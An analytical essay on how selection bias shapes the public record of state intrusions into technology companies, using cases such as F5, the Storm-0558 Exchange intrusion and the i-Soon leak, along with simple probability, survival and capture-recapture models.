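# Selection Bias in the Public Record of State Intrusions into Technology Companies

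## How does a state intrusion enter the public record?

Governments break into technology companies to copy source code, research and customer data, and sometimes to use a company's products to get into its customers' networks. A state intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems by a government's hackers or by people working for it. Outsiders learn about these intrusions from the public record, meaning all the openly available accounts: company disclosures, security firms' reports, government notices, court papers, journalism, leaks, and the databases that researchers build from these. Security teams use this record to judge which attacks to expect, how long an intruder can stay unnoticed and which defences seem to work. AI developers who worry about the theft of their models do the same.

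An intrusion enters the public record only if somebody notices it, works out what it was and decides to disclose it, and competent intruders try to avoid being noticed. This creates selection bias, the error that arises when the visible cases differ systematically from those one wants to study. The size and direction of the error depend on the steps between the break-in and the published account, which are easiest to see in a real case.

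### The steps, in the case of F5

F5 is a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products direct and filter network traffic for large companies and government agencies. People briefed on the investigation told Bloomberg that hackers got into F5's network in late 2023 through a flaw in the company's own software, an account repeated in Security Boulevard's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Spent a Year-Plus Inside F5 Systems* (2025). The way an intruder first gets in is called the initial access vector. Besides software flaws, common vectors include stolen passwords and deceptive messages.

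Bloomberg's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported, from F5's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the intrusion was discovered on August 9, 2025. The dwell time, which is the time between first access and discovery, was roughly twenty months if the hackers first gained access in late 2023. But F5's representatives told customers only that the hackers had been inside for at least 12 months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025). So the dwell time can be uncertain by about eight months even in a heavily covered case.

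After discovering an intrusion, the victim has to work out what the intruders took. F5 found that they had copied portions of the BIG-IP source code and details of flaws it was still working on. F5 (2025) wrote in its filing that it had "no evidence" of access to several other systems. How reassuring that is depends on how much evidence survived. Mandiant, Google's incident-response consultancy, warns in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that capable intruders wipe system logs, and that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves companies unable to establish how a long intrusion began. The fuller edition, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), reports evidence of data theft in 40 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The other 60 percent must include both cases without theft and cases in which theft left no trace. A company that finds an intruder but no sign of theft may well close the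 matter as a minor incident, and the case then never enters the public record.

The next step is attribution, the judgement that a particular state or group carried out the intrusion. F5 wrote of a "nation-state" threat actor but, as TechInformed noted, its filing did not attribute the intrusion to a country. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that China was responsible, which China's foreign ministry called groundless. According to the same press account, F5 sent customers a guide for finding Brickstorm, malware that Mandiant links to a Chinese espionage group. The guide supports the attribution to China, but the public knows of it only through unnamed people as well.

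The F5 intrusion was disclosed, meaning released to the public, on October 15, 67 days after it was discovered. Part of that wait had official approval, because on September 12 the US Department of Justice determined that a delay was warranted under a provision in the SEC's reporting form. A confidential report to a government is not disclosure, so the case was missing from the public record for more than a month after the Justice Department knew about it.

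The last two steps are publishing the case in usable detail and entering it in a database under that database's rules. If a report says only that a state stole source code, researchers can count the intrusion but not the techniques used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* takes only incidents whose perpetrator is suspected of ties to a state. If F5 had written of an "unauthorised party" and nobody had talked to reporters, the same theft would have been recorded as an ordinary corporate breach, and no count of state intrusions would include it.

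### The chance of being recorded

Each step can be written as a probability that is conditional on the case having passed the steps before it, and the chance of reaching the public record is their product. With the steps grouped into three:

$$P(\text{recorded}) = P(\text{discovered}) \times P(\text{disclosed} \mid \text{discovered}) \times P(\text{attributed and published} \mid \text{disclosed})$$

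Suppose that victims or others discover half of all state intrusions, that one in five of the discovered cases reaches the public, and that half of those come with an attribution and a usable account. Then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

and there are about twenty intrusions for each one on record. These inputs are invented. Nobody has measured them for state intrusions, and the answer is sensitive to each: if only one discovered case in ten becomes public, the figure is forty. None of the three filters looks extreme by itself, and together they still remove 95 percent of the cases.

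The order of the steps can vary. A security firm may attribute an intrusion before the victim discloses it, and outsiders such as police forces or security companies often learn of an intrusion before the victim does. Outsiders alerted the victim in 34 percent of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The product still holds as long as each factor is conditional on the steps that came before it.

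*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3 percent of all cyber incidents appear to be publicly reported, with reporting biased by the victim's revenue and industry and by the type of incident. This is close to the invented 5 percent but doesn't confirm it, because the estimate isn't specific to state espionage.

### When a low rate misleads

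A recording rate of 5 percent does not by itself distort proportions or averages. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 intrusions began with a software flaw and 400 with a stolen password. If every intrusion has the same 5 percent chance of being recorded, the record will hold about 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second, so the share of software flaws will still be about 60 percent. The record badly understates the total, and with a sample of 50, luck alone could easily move the 60 percent by seven points either way, but the share is not biased in either direction.

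Now let the rates differ. Say an intruder with a valid password looks like an employee at work, so that 2 percent of those cases reach the record, against 8 percent of the cases that began with a software flaw. The record then holds 48 and 8, and software flaws appear to account for 86 percent of intrusions. The overall recording rate has hardly changed, at 5.6 percent. What did the damage is the ratio between the two rates:

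$$\text{recorded odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{recording rate of kind A}}{\text{recording rate of kind B}}$$

Here the true odds of 1.5 to 1 become 6 to 1 in the public record, because the more common kind of intrusion is four times as likely to be recorded as the other.

Averages behave the same way. If $x$ is some quantity such as dwell time, and $r$ is each intrusion's chance of being recorded, with mean $\bar{r}$, the average in a large record is off by

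$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, r)}{\bar{r}}$$

which is zero when the two are unrelated. If half of all intrusions last 30 days and have an 8 percent chance of being recorded, and half last 400 days and have a 2 percent chance, the true average is 215 days and the recorded one 104. Collecting more cases through the same filters would make the 104 more precise and no more correct.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report, how many people or systems are exposed, and how often harm occurs per exposure. Trends are somewhat more reliable than absolute counts if reporting bias stays constant, but for state intrusions it has not. When Segal launched the Council on Foreign Relations' database, he wrote in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* that it was hard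 to tell whether attacks were increasing or companies and governments were simply identifying more of them. He also observed that governments rarely called each other out in public before 2014, and did so much more often from around the time the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for industrial espionage. A rise in recorded intrusions across those years therefore partly reflects governments' greater willingness to accuse each other publicly.

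### Silent theft and attacks that announce themselves

The clearest difference in recording rates is between quiet copying and ransomware. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them, so the victim cannot open its files and usually finds a ransom note. When intruders copy a company's source code, the original stays in place and the company's systems keep working. The company may never discover the theft, or may discover it only years later when someone exploits a flaw that the thieves found in the stolen code.

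Mandiant's figures for 2025 fit this. The attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44 percent of ransomware cases, against 14 percent of all cases. Ransomware made up 13 percent of the firm's investigations, so it accounts for about 6 of those 14 percentage points. Most of the remainder presumably came from criminals who stole data and threatened to publish it. Whether a data thief contacts the victim therefore depends on the thief's motive. An extortionist has to make contact to get paid, while a spy who copies the same files gains by saying nothing and may want to come back.

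In *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (2024), Oppenheimer tested the pattern on a wider set of cases, consisting of attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He recorded when each attack occurred and when the media first reported it, then analyzed the delay with survival models, which medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack breached the confidentiality of information (by copying it), its integrity (by tampering with it) or its availability (by locking people out). He argues that the attacks still missing from the record probably resemble those that took longest to surface, and so are least likely to be the work of non-state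 attackers or to target availability. Nobody can directly check this extrapolation from slowly reported attacks to unreported ones, but it is hard to think of a reason why the unreported attacks would show the opposite pattern.

A ransomware attack is obvious to the victim but not to the public, and the victim can pay and keep quiet. The contrast with state intrusions is in how victims discover them, and the later filters may narrow or widen it.

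### Where the accounts come from

Listed companies such as F5 file disclosures because securities law requires them to tell investors about serious incidents. The company filing the disclosure knows the most about the incident, and lawyers review the wording.

Yearly reports pool many cases. The best known is probably M-Trends, which Mandiant has published since 2010. Each edition covers intrusions that Mandiant's consultants investigated in the previous year, for organisations that had noticed something or been told of it and then brought the firm in. Its percentages therefore don't describe hacking in general, although readers often assume they do. In 2025 the investigations took more than 500,000 hours, and the high-tech sector was the largest group, at 17 percent. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the clusters of activity that Mandiant observed, and financially motivated groups 41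 percent. Mandiant removes whatever would identify its clients, and its percentages for initial access vectors count only cases in which investigators could identify the vector. Ali and Hicks note that in the previous year's edition the vector was unknown in 34 percent of cases, and that Mandiant did not state the number of cases.

A report on a single campaign gives more detail than a yearly report, which covers many. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), written by Google's analysts and published three weeks before F5's disclosure, describes one espionage campaign against American law firms, software providers and others. Google chooses which campaigns to describe in this detail. Governments also choose what to make public when they issue advisories describing an attacker's methods or indict named hackers. Indictments give unusual detail about people and dates, but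 prosecutors write them to support a charge. Press investigations can supply what a company leaves out, as Bloomberg's did on China and F5, but they rely on sources whom readers cannot assess. Leaks from an intelligence agency or one of its contractors are the rarest kind of source. Because they come from the attacker's side, they can reveal an intrusion that the victim never noticed.

Trackers compile all of this into lists. The Council on Foreign Relations draws on government releases, security firms, the press and older lists, including one from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Council acknowledges that its tracker over-reports countries where English is widely spoken, that agencies and firms withhold some of what they know, and that the tracker has probably missed some incidents entirely. CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since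 2006* (2025) covers state actions, espionage, and attacks with losses above a million dollars. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) omits cases lost to "non-detection or nondisclosure", according to its *Methodology*. Academics compiled the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which has 433 incidents, and their Modern War Institute article *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* acknowledges that they can moderate the bias of open sources but not remove it.

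*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) combines three repositories of public reports on advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for stealthy, usually state-backed hacking groups. It argues that the resulting sample is representative enough to approximate the truth. Combining repositories helps fill the gaps in any one collection, but it can't correct for the absence of intrusions that were never discovered or never made public, because all three repositories lack them.

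The same limit applies to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Analysts use its entries, called techniques and sub-techniques, as a common vocabulary for coding reports, so they can count how many groups used a given method. But *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) cautions that its own counts include only techniques that experts identified and then reported, so a method that nobody spotted has a count of zero.

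Lists also omit any intrusion that is still undiscovered or undisclosed on the day they are compiled. This is truncation, the complete absence from a data set of cases beyond some limit. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) describes the resulting false impression that incidents have become rarer in recent years. CSIS adds old incidents to its timeline as it learns of them, so its count for recent years keeps rising. A count made at the end of 2024 of state intrusions that began in 2023 could not have included the one at F5, which was not yet public.

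## What can be known about intrusions that nobody discovered?

An undiscovered intrusion does not appear in any incident database, but it may have left traces, such as unread log entries, malicious files in a security firm's archive, or a record held by a rival intelligence agency. Researchers who find such traces can sometimes identify what was missing from the public record at the time. Without traces, they must reason from the cases that became public.

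### Reasoning from the cases that surfaced late

Oppenheimer compares missing cyberattacks to the uncounted casualties of wars. He writes that other researchers have either ignored the missing attacks or argued that the reported ones are representative of them. He relies instead on the reported attacks that took longest to surface.

A simple model shows why this should work. Suppose that intrusions of a given kind come to light at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. The share still hidden after $t$ years is then

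$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If half of all intrusions are noisy, with a discovery rate of 1 per year, and half are quiet, with a rate of 0.2, then after five years less than 1 percent of the noisy ones and 37 percent of the quiet ones are still hidden. Quiet intrusions therefore make up 98 percent of the undiscovered cases. They also make up 88 percent of the cases discovered in the fifth year, but only 22 percent of those discovered in the first. Cases discovered late are thus a much better guide to the undiscovered ones than the whole record is.

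Intrusions discovered late can't be used to estimate how many will never be discovered. It is plausible that some never will be. Mandiant reports that espionage groups favour routers and other network devices that ordinary monitoring software doesn't cover, as in the Brickstorm cases, and that these devices store so little data that investigators often find few traces. Once the company's logs have also expired, there may be no evidence left. Survival models can't be used to determine how many such intrusions there are. A medical researcher using one knows how many patients are still alive when the study ends, but nobody knows how many intrusions are still hidden.

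A long delay can also have little to do with stealth, because Oppenheimer measures the time until the media first reported an attack, including any time when the victim knew and kept quiet. Security teams have probably also caught some intruders within hours, removed them and told nobody. Those cases are missing from the public record too, and attacks reported late are a poor guide to them. It is also unclear how far the results apply to companies, since the data cover attacks by or against Five Eyes governments, and a software company has different monitoring and different duties to disclose.

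The public record very likely under-represents quiet theft by states, but the delays can't show by how much. Even a bias of unknown size casts doubt on arguments that rest on an absence of attacks. Scholars of international relations use recorded attacks to judge how much states hold back in cyberspace, but Oppenheimer doubts that they have measured this restraint accurately.

### Who notices an intruder?

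Victims noticed the intruder themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. An outsider alerted them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 percent. Spies rarely announce themselves, because they gain by staying silent. The main exceptions are operations in which a state steals files to publish them.

Mandiant's headline figures don't separate espionage from other intrusions. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, outsiders account for 34 of the remaining 86, or about 40 percent. The share for espionage could well be higher, because spies often work from devices that the victim can't monitor.

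Mandiant only investigates intrusions that somebody has discovered, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a victim will notice an intruder. In a year with 1,000 intrusions, for example, victims might notice 52, outsiders might notice 34 and attackers might announce 14, leaving 900 undiscovered. The published percentages would be the same in a year when victims noticed 520, outsiders noticed 340, attackers announced 140 and none went undiscovered.

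The trend is ambiguous for the same reason. In 2024 victims and outsiders each accounted for 43 percent of discoveries. The victims' share then rose to 52 percent, which Mandiant takes as a sign that organisations are getting better at monitoring themselves. That may be right, but the share would also have risen if outsiders had reported fewer intrusions.

### The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

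The discovery of a large espionage campaign in 2023 depended on a single Microsoft customer. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and describes as based in China had obtained a signing key, a cryptographic secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. Because of a separate flaw, the key gave access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

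In mid-June the State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. It could do so because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and because its analysts had written their own alert rule for that log, called Big Yellow Taxi. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging. The licence alone would not have been enough, since few organisations analysed this very large log in detail. The rule had also produced false alarms before, and the activity behind the June alerts could have passed for normal use, so it would have been quite ordinary for an analyst to dismiss them.

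After the State Department contacted Microsoft, the company identified 21 more victims, most of which had no means of discovering the intrusion themselves. Without that one customer's alert, none of the 22 might have been on record, at least for a while. Because one discovery can reveal many victims, these 22 provide much less evidence about how often victims discover intrusions than 22 separate cases would.

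The lack of logs also limited what the victims could establish afterwards. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had accessed the department's mail on June 21, but logs it provided later showed access as early as June 6. Commerce couldn't check earlier activity itself, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers without the premium licence. British investigators had the same difficulty. The published start date of the whole campaign, May 15, may also be too late, because logs are normally kept for only 30 days.

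The theft of the key is almost an undiscovered intrusion. The hackers used the key, so they must have obtained it, but nine months after the alert Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses and did not know how or when they got it. Microsoft suspected a 2021 break-in to its corporate network by the same group, but had no direct evidence connecting that break-in to the theft. If the hackers had used the key only against customers without the premium log, Microsoft might still not know that it had been stolen.

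### Searching old data for attacks that nobody noticed

Security firms keep large archives, which researchers can later search for things nobody recognised at the time. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) did this for zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it is publicly disclosed. Bilge worked at Symantec, which made Norton antivirus and had records of the program files downloaded on 11 million customers' computers since February 2008.

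The researchers started from flaws that were already public and looked up which malicious programs exploited them. They took the digital fingerprints of those programs from Symantec's detection records, then searched the download records for the earliest copy of each program. If a copy had reached a customer's computer before the flaw became public, somebody had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

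The search found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before the flaws became public, with an average of 312 days. Three flaws were used on a large scale, but attacks on each of the other 15 reached at most 102 of the 11 million computers, and in four cases just one. Attacks on so few computers could easily escape attention.

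Bilge and Dumitras name selection bias as the biggest threat to their results, because the records came only from Symantec customers who had agreed to share data. The search also missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had publicly listed for the same years, partly because the download records covered programs but not documents. Hackers used one of the missed flaws to break into RSA, a security company, in 2011. Industry researchers link that intrusion to Storm-0558, so the search missed the kind of case that matters for technology companies. The method also can't find attacks on flaws that are still secret, because researchers need the later disclosure to know what to look for.

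RAND, an American research institute, got around this last limit by obtaining rare access to a collection of zero-day flaws and the tools that exploit them. It measured how long such flaws last and how often somebody else finds the same one. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a summary of the work, reports that the collection held more than 200 flaws and that such flaws can stay undetected for years. This is evidence that attackers can have secret ways in for a long time, but it doesn't show how many organisations they used them against.

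### What leaked files add

In 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The files included scripts from an NSA team called Territorial Dispute. After breaking into a computer, NSA operators ran these scripts to check whether another country's hackers were already there. Researchers at CrySyS Lab, a Hungarian university laboratory, spent a year matching the scripts' numbered signatures to known malware. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018), the scripts show that the NSA was tracking at least 45 state hacking operations in 2013.

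Security firms already knew of some of the 45, and a few belonged to the United States or its allies, so the number is not a count of operations missing from the public record. CrySyS Lab could definitively identify only a handful, though it had plausible guesses about many others. The scripts do provide some dates, because the NSA team added its signatures in order. The team seems to have been tracking tools of a group called Dark Hotel in 2011, about three years before the security industry discovered them. A count of state hacking groups based on public reports in 2012 would therefore have left Dark Hotel out.

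Other researchers have since filled some of the gaps. In 2018 the Russian security firm Kaspersky identified signature 27 as a previously unreported operation that had been active from 2009 to 2017. Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* describes about 20 victims, including military organisations, and says the real number was probably much greater. The operation ran for at least eight years before anyone published an account of it, and that account resulted from a leak.

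Signature 37 on the NSA's list was a single file name, which CrySyS Lab had tentatively matched to a Chinese group. Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020), a post on a research blog, linked it instead to previously undescribed malware containing traces of Farsi. Somebody had submitted copies to VirusTotal, a shared malware archive, in February 2013. Some antivirus products flagged parts of the malware as generically suspicious, but for seven years nobody connected the parts or recognised an espionage operation. The known victims were all in Iran, and Epic Turla suggests that the NSA came across the malware because it was hacking the same Iranian machines. The NSA's list has its own selection bias, towards malware on computers that the NSA wanted to break into.

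The i-Soon leak of February 2024 came from the attackers' side. An unknown person posted on GitHub internal files from i-Soon, a private Chinese company that hacked for government clients. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) reported that the files covered eight years of contracts and described targets within at least 20 foreign governments and territories. Analysts at the security firm SentinelOne counted at least 14 governments among the targets, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Hotham and Teng (2024), reporting for AFP, could not immediately verify the contents, although Mandiant's chief analyst saw every reason to think they were authentic.

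Much of the activity was already familiar. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects the company to three groups the security industry had already named: RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. SentinelOne also found that activity analysts had been tracking as the work of separate groups now appeared to involve one contractor. So in this case the public record included a fair amount of the hacking, but analysts had misjudged who was behind it. The files alone don't give a rate of discovery. To calculate one, someone would have to check whether each victim named in them knew of the intrusion, and whether any public account existed before the leak.

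HarfangLab, a security firm, also concludes from the files that contractors may break into an organisation first and then look for a client who wants the data. A company may therefore be a victim even if it seems to have nothing a foreign government would ask for, and it may not think to look for an intrusion.

Attackers' internal records can also include failed operations. DomainTools describes leaked documents from APT35, an Iranian state group, that include performance reports, supervisors' approvals and quotas. Complete files of this kind could provide the total number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate and is missing from the public record. But i-Soon and APT35 are known through leaks, so they may not be typical. An organisation that can't keep its own files secret may well be worse than others at hiding its intrusions, in which case the leaks would make the public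 record look more complete than it is.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of intrusions from two lists. Suppose that list A has 60 cases and list B has 40, and that 12 cases are on both. List A then contains 12 of list B's 40 cases, or 30 percent. If it also contains 30 percent of all intrusions, the total is 60 divided by 0.3:

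$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of shared cases. Together the lists contain 88 different intrusions, so by this estimate another 112 are on neither. Chance alone makes the estimate very uncertain. A common variant of the formula for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 117 to 265.

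The bigger problem is that the estimate is valid only if being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, and compilers of public lists read each other's work. The Council on Foreign Relations, for instance, draws on CSIS's list. Suppose that 6 of the 12 shared cases are on list B only because its compilers copied them from list A. Without those, list B has 34 cases, of which 6 are shared, and the estimate rises by 140 intrusions to 60 × 34 / 6 = 340.

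The estimate can be too low even if nobody copies anything, because some intrusions are easier to find than others. In the following invented example, a noisy intrusion has a one in two chance of being on list A and a one in three chance of being on list B. For a quiet intrusion, the chances are one in ten and one in fifteen.

| Kind of intrusion | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
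| Noisy | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet | 300 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 360 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The lists again have 60 and 40 cases, with 12 in common, so the formula still gives 200, but the true number is 360. The noisy intrusions produce most of the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are. This probably happens with real lists too, since anything that makes an intrusion conspicuous to one security firm tends to make it conspicuous to others.

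Some errors push the estimate up instead. Two firms that work in different regions will share few cases, as the NSA and Western security firms did in Iran, and the small overlap inflates the estimate. Analysts can also miss that two reports describe the same intrusion, especially when firms use different names for the same hackers. If they had missed four such matches, the true overlap would be 16 and the estimate would fall to 150.

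The numbers in Bilge and Dumitras can be used to estimate the total number of exploited zero-day flaws, though not the number of intrusions. Their search found 18 flaws, Symantec's analysts had listed 31, and 7 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 18 × 31 / 7, or about 80, compared with 42 on the two lists combined. The estimate is shaky because the paper's yearly figures for the analysts' list add up to 43 flaws, not 31, and using 43 would raise it to about 110. The direction of the remaining bias is also unclear. Both lists came from Symantec, which would tend to increase the overlap and lower the estimate, but the search was poor at finding certain kinds of attack that the analysts had found by other means, which would have the opposite effect.

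No adjustment for overlap can account for intrusions that could not be on either list. Suppose the world in the table also contained 1,000 break-ins through devices that keep no logs, by hackers who never made a mistake and whose files never leaked. The lists would still have 60 and 40 cases with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 200.

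## Which discovered intrusions do companies keep quiet about?

A company that discovers an intrusion can often choose whether to disclose it. Some reasons for silence last only weeks or months, so the company discloses the intrusion late. Other reasons never expire, and the public may then never learn of the intrusion. Researchers can correct intrusion counts fairly well for late disclosure, but much less easily for permanent silence.

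### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to speak

The reasons for keeping quiet temporarily are mostly practical. While investigators are working out which machines the intruders control, an announcement would warn the intruders, who could erase evidence or switch to an entry point that the company hasn't found. If the intruders copied details of unfixed software flaws, the company will want to release fixes before other hackers look for the same flaws. The police or an intelligence agency may also ask the company to wait while they investigate or warn other victims.

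The lasting reasons have more to do with money. Customers may leave, the share price may fall, and customers or shareholders may sue. Companies that keep quiet most often say the attack was immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. Their real reason is probably fear of the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure, according to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

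The law may require a company to disclose an intrusion. A company may also prefer to announce it if a customer, a reporter or the hackers are likely to reveal it otherwise, and some companies want to warn other potential targets of the same hackers.

Most victims of Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that Google traced to China, seem to have kept quiet. Google announced in January 2010 that the hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and attacked at least twenty other large companies. Press reports soon put the total above thirty. Adobe acknowledged an attack the same day as Google, and a few others followed, including Juniper Networks and Rackspace. Even if six companies came forward, that is at most a fifth of the reported total. The rest can't all have been unaware of the attack, since Google said it was notifying the other victims.

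Google also had an unusual reason to disclose its intrusion. In the same announcement, it said that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results and might leave China, so the intrusion was part of its case against the Chinese government. Companies that wanted to keep doing business in China had a reason to stay quiet. The public learned in 2011 that the bank Morgan Stanley was another victim, but only because a different group of hackers stole and published the emails of a security firm the bank had hired.

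### Do companies hide the worse attacks?

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) looked for evidence in share prices. They combined two databases of cyberattacks and kept 276 attacks from 2010 to 2015 on 156 companies listed in the United States. They counted an attack as withheld if the company knew of it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. By this definition, companies withheld 47 attacks and disclosed 143 themselves. Outsiders revealed the other 86, and the companies called them immaterial or, in 30 cases, ignored the report.

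The researchers then measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market once investors learned of the attack.

| How the attack became known | Attacks | Change over about three days | Change over about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company withheld it and an outsider discovered it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider revealed it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

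Only the share-price declines after withheld attacks were statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that companies hide the more damaging attacks, but investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself. A severity index based on the type and amount of stolen data avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on share prices. On its ten-point scale, the withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and the disclosed ones 4.32, a small difference that is significant only at the 10 percent level. The companies' own damage estimates were also higher for withheld attacks, but only 32 attacks across both groups had one.

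Amir and colleagues also estimated when silence pays, using a 1985 model by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye. Suppose that investors think there is a probability $q$ that a silent company is hiding an attack, and that hidden attacks cost an average of $L$ percent of a company's value. The shares of a silent company are then already $qL$ percent lower than they would otherwise be. A manager gains by disclosing an attack that costs less than this, and by hiding one that costs more. The largest loss that managers will disclose is therefore

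$$T = qL$$

The withheld attacks give an estimate of 3.56 percent for $L$. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and $T$, their average is half of $T$, so $T$ is twice 0.72 percent, or 1.44 percent. Hence

$$q = \frac{T}{L} = \frac{1.44}{3.56} \approx 0.40$$

The 40 percent figure means that managers disclose an attack of this size when investors already see about a 40 percent chance that there was one. It is not the share of attacks that companies hide. Investors rarely have grounds for that much suspicion, so silence is usually better for the share price. The estimate is rough because it relies on a 0.72 percent decline that could be due to chance. It is too low if part of the 3.56 percent decline was a penalty for concealment.

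The study's sample omits withheld attacks that no outsider discovered. Fraudulent charges on customers' cards can expose an attack on a retailer, as they did at Target, but stolen source code produces no such charges. About three quarters of the attacks in the sample were thefts of confidential data such as card numbers and passwords. Thefts of intellectual property share a category with attacks that disrupt services, and that category contains only 58 cases.

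For the same reason, one apparently encouraging result about technology companies is hard to interpret. High-tech companies, which here include drug makers, accounted for 22 percent of the disclosed attacks but only 9 percent of the withheld ones. They may be more candid because they are more exposed to lawsuits, or they may discover attacks sooner. But outsiders may be less likely to notice the attacks that technology companies withhold, in which case many of those attacks are missing from the sample.

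There is better evidence that clear legal duties change managers' behaviour. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks came to light. Managers were less likely to trade on what they knew where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where the decision was left to them.

### Why stolen source code often falls outside the law

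The clearest duties to disclose an intrusion concern personal data. Every American state requires companies to notify residents when somebody steals certain kinds of information about them, such as social security numbers, and the European Union has a similar law. Source code and lists of software flaws normally contain no personal data, so a company may have no duty to tell customers that somebody stole the source code of a product they rely on, even if that puts them in more danger than the theft of a customer database would.

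Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also report a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of determining that it is material, under a rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023, as Anagnosti and Llewellyn (2025) explain in *The future of the SEC’s cybersecurity disclosure rules*. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must make this judgement without unreasonable delay, but the four days start only once it has done so.

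The theft of source code can easily fail this test, because the company still has its code and can go on selling its products. If somebody later uses the code to find flaws, much of the harm falls on customers. The same loss also matters less to a larger company, since $200 million is 2 percent of the value of a $10 billion company but only 0.01 percent of the value of a $2 trillion one. Damage to a company's reputation counts too, but the largest technology companies can absorb a very serious theft without much effect on their value. In Amir and colleagues' sample, the companies in the immaterial cases had an average market value of $85 billion, compared with $48 billion for the disclosed attacks and $27 billion for the withheld ones. A private company has no public shareholders to inform. OpenAI, for example, said nothing publicly about a 2023 breach until the press reported it the next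 year.

Microsoft's disclosure of a theft in 2013, a decade before the SEC's rule, shows how much a company can leave out. That February, Microsoft said in a short statement that malicious software had infected a small number of its computers and that it had no evidence of customer data being affected. In October 2017 Reuters, citing five former employees, reported that the hackers had also broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in its products, including Windows. Until then, anyone compiling a list of intrusions would have recorded this one as a minor infection.

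According to Reuters, Microsoft compared the flaws in the database with attacks on other organisations. It found that hackers had used some of the flaws in those attacks, but concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Some of the former employees thought the comparison had too little data to be conclusive. Microsoft fixed the flaws, probably within months, so protecting customers in the meantime can't explain the years of silence that followed. Researchers have not settled whether the hackers who broke into Microsoft worked for a government, so the case may not belong in a count of state intrusions.

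F5 disclosed the theft of its source code and flaw details after a delay that the SEC's rule allows. If the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, a company can wait up to 30 days beyond its normal deadline. The Attorney General can extend this by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, by 60 more. F5 disclosed 33 days after the Justice Department's determination, which is consistent with a single 30-day delay. Those 33 days were only about half of its 67-day wait. F5 released fixes for its products when it filed its report. It wrote that the intrusion had not had a material impact on its operations and that it was still assessing the financial effects, which another company might have treated as grounds for not filing.

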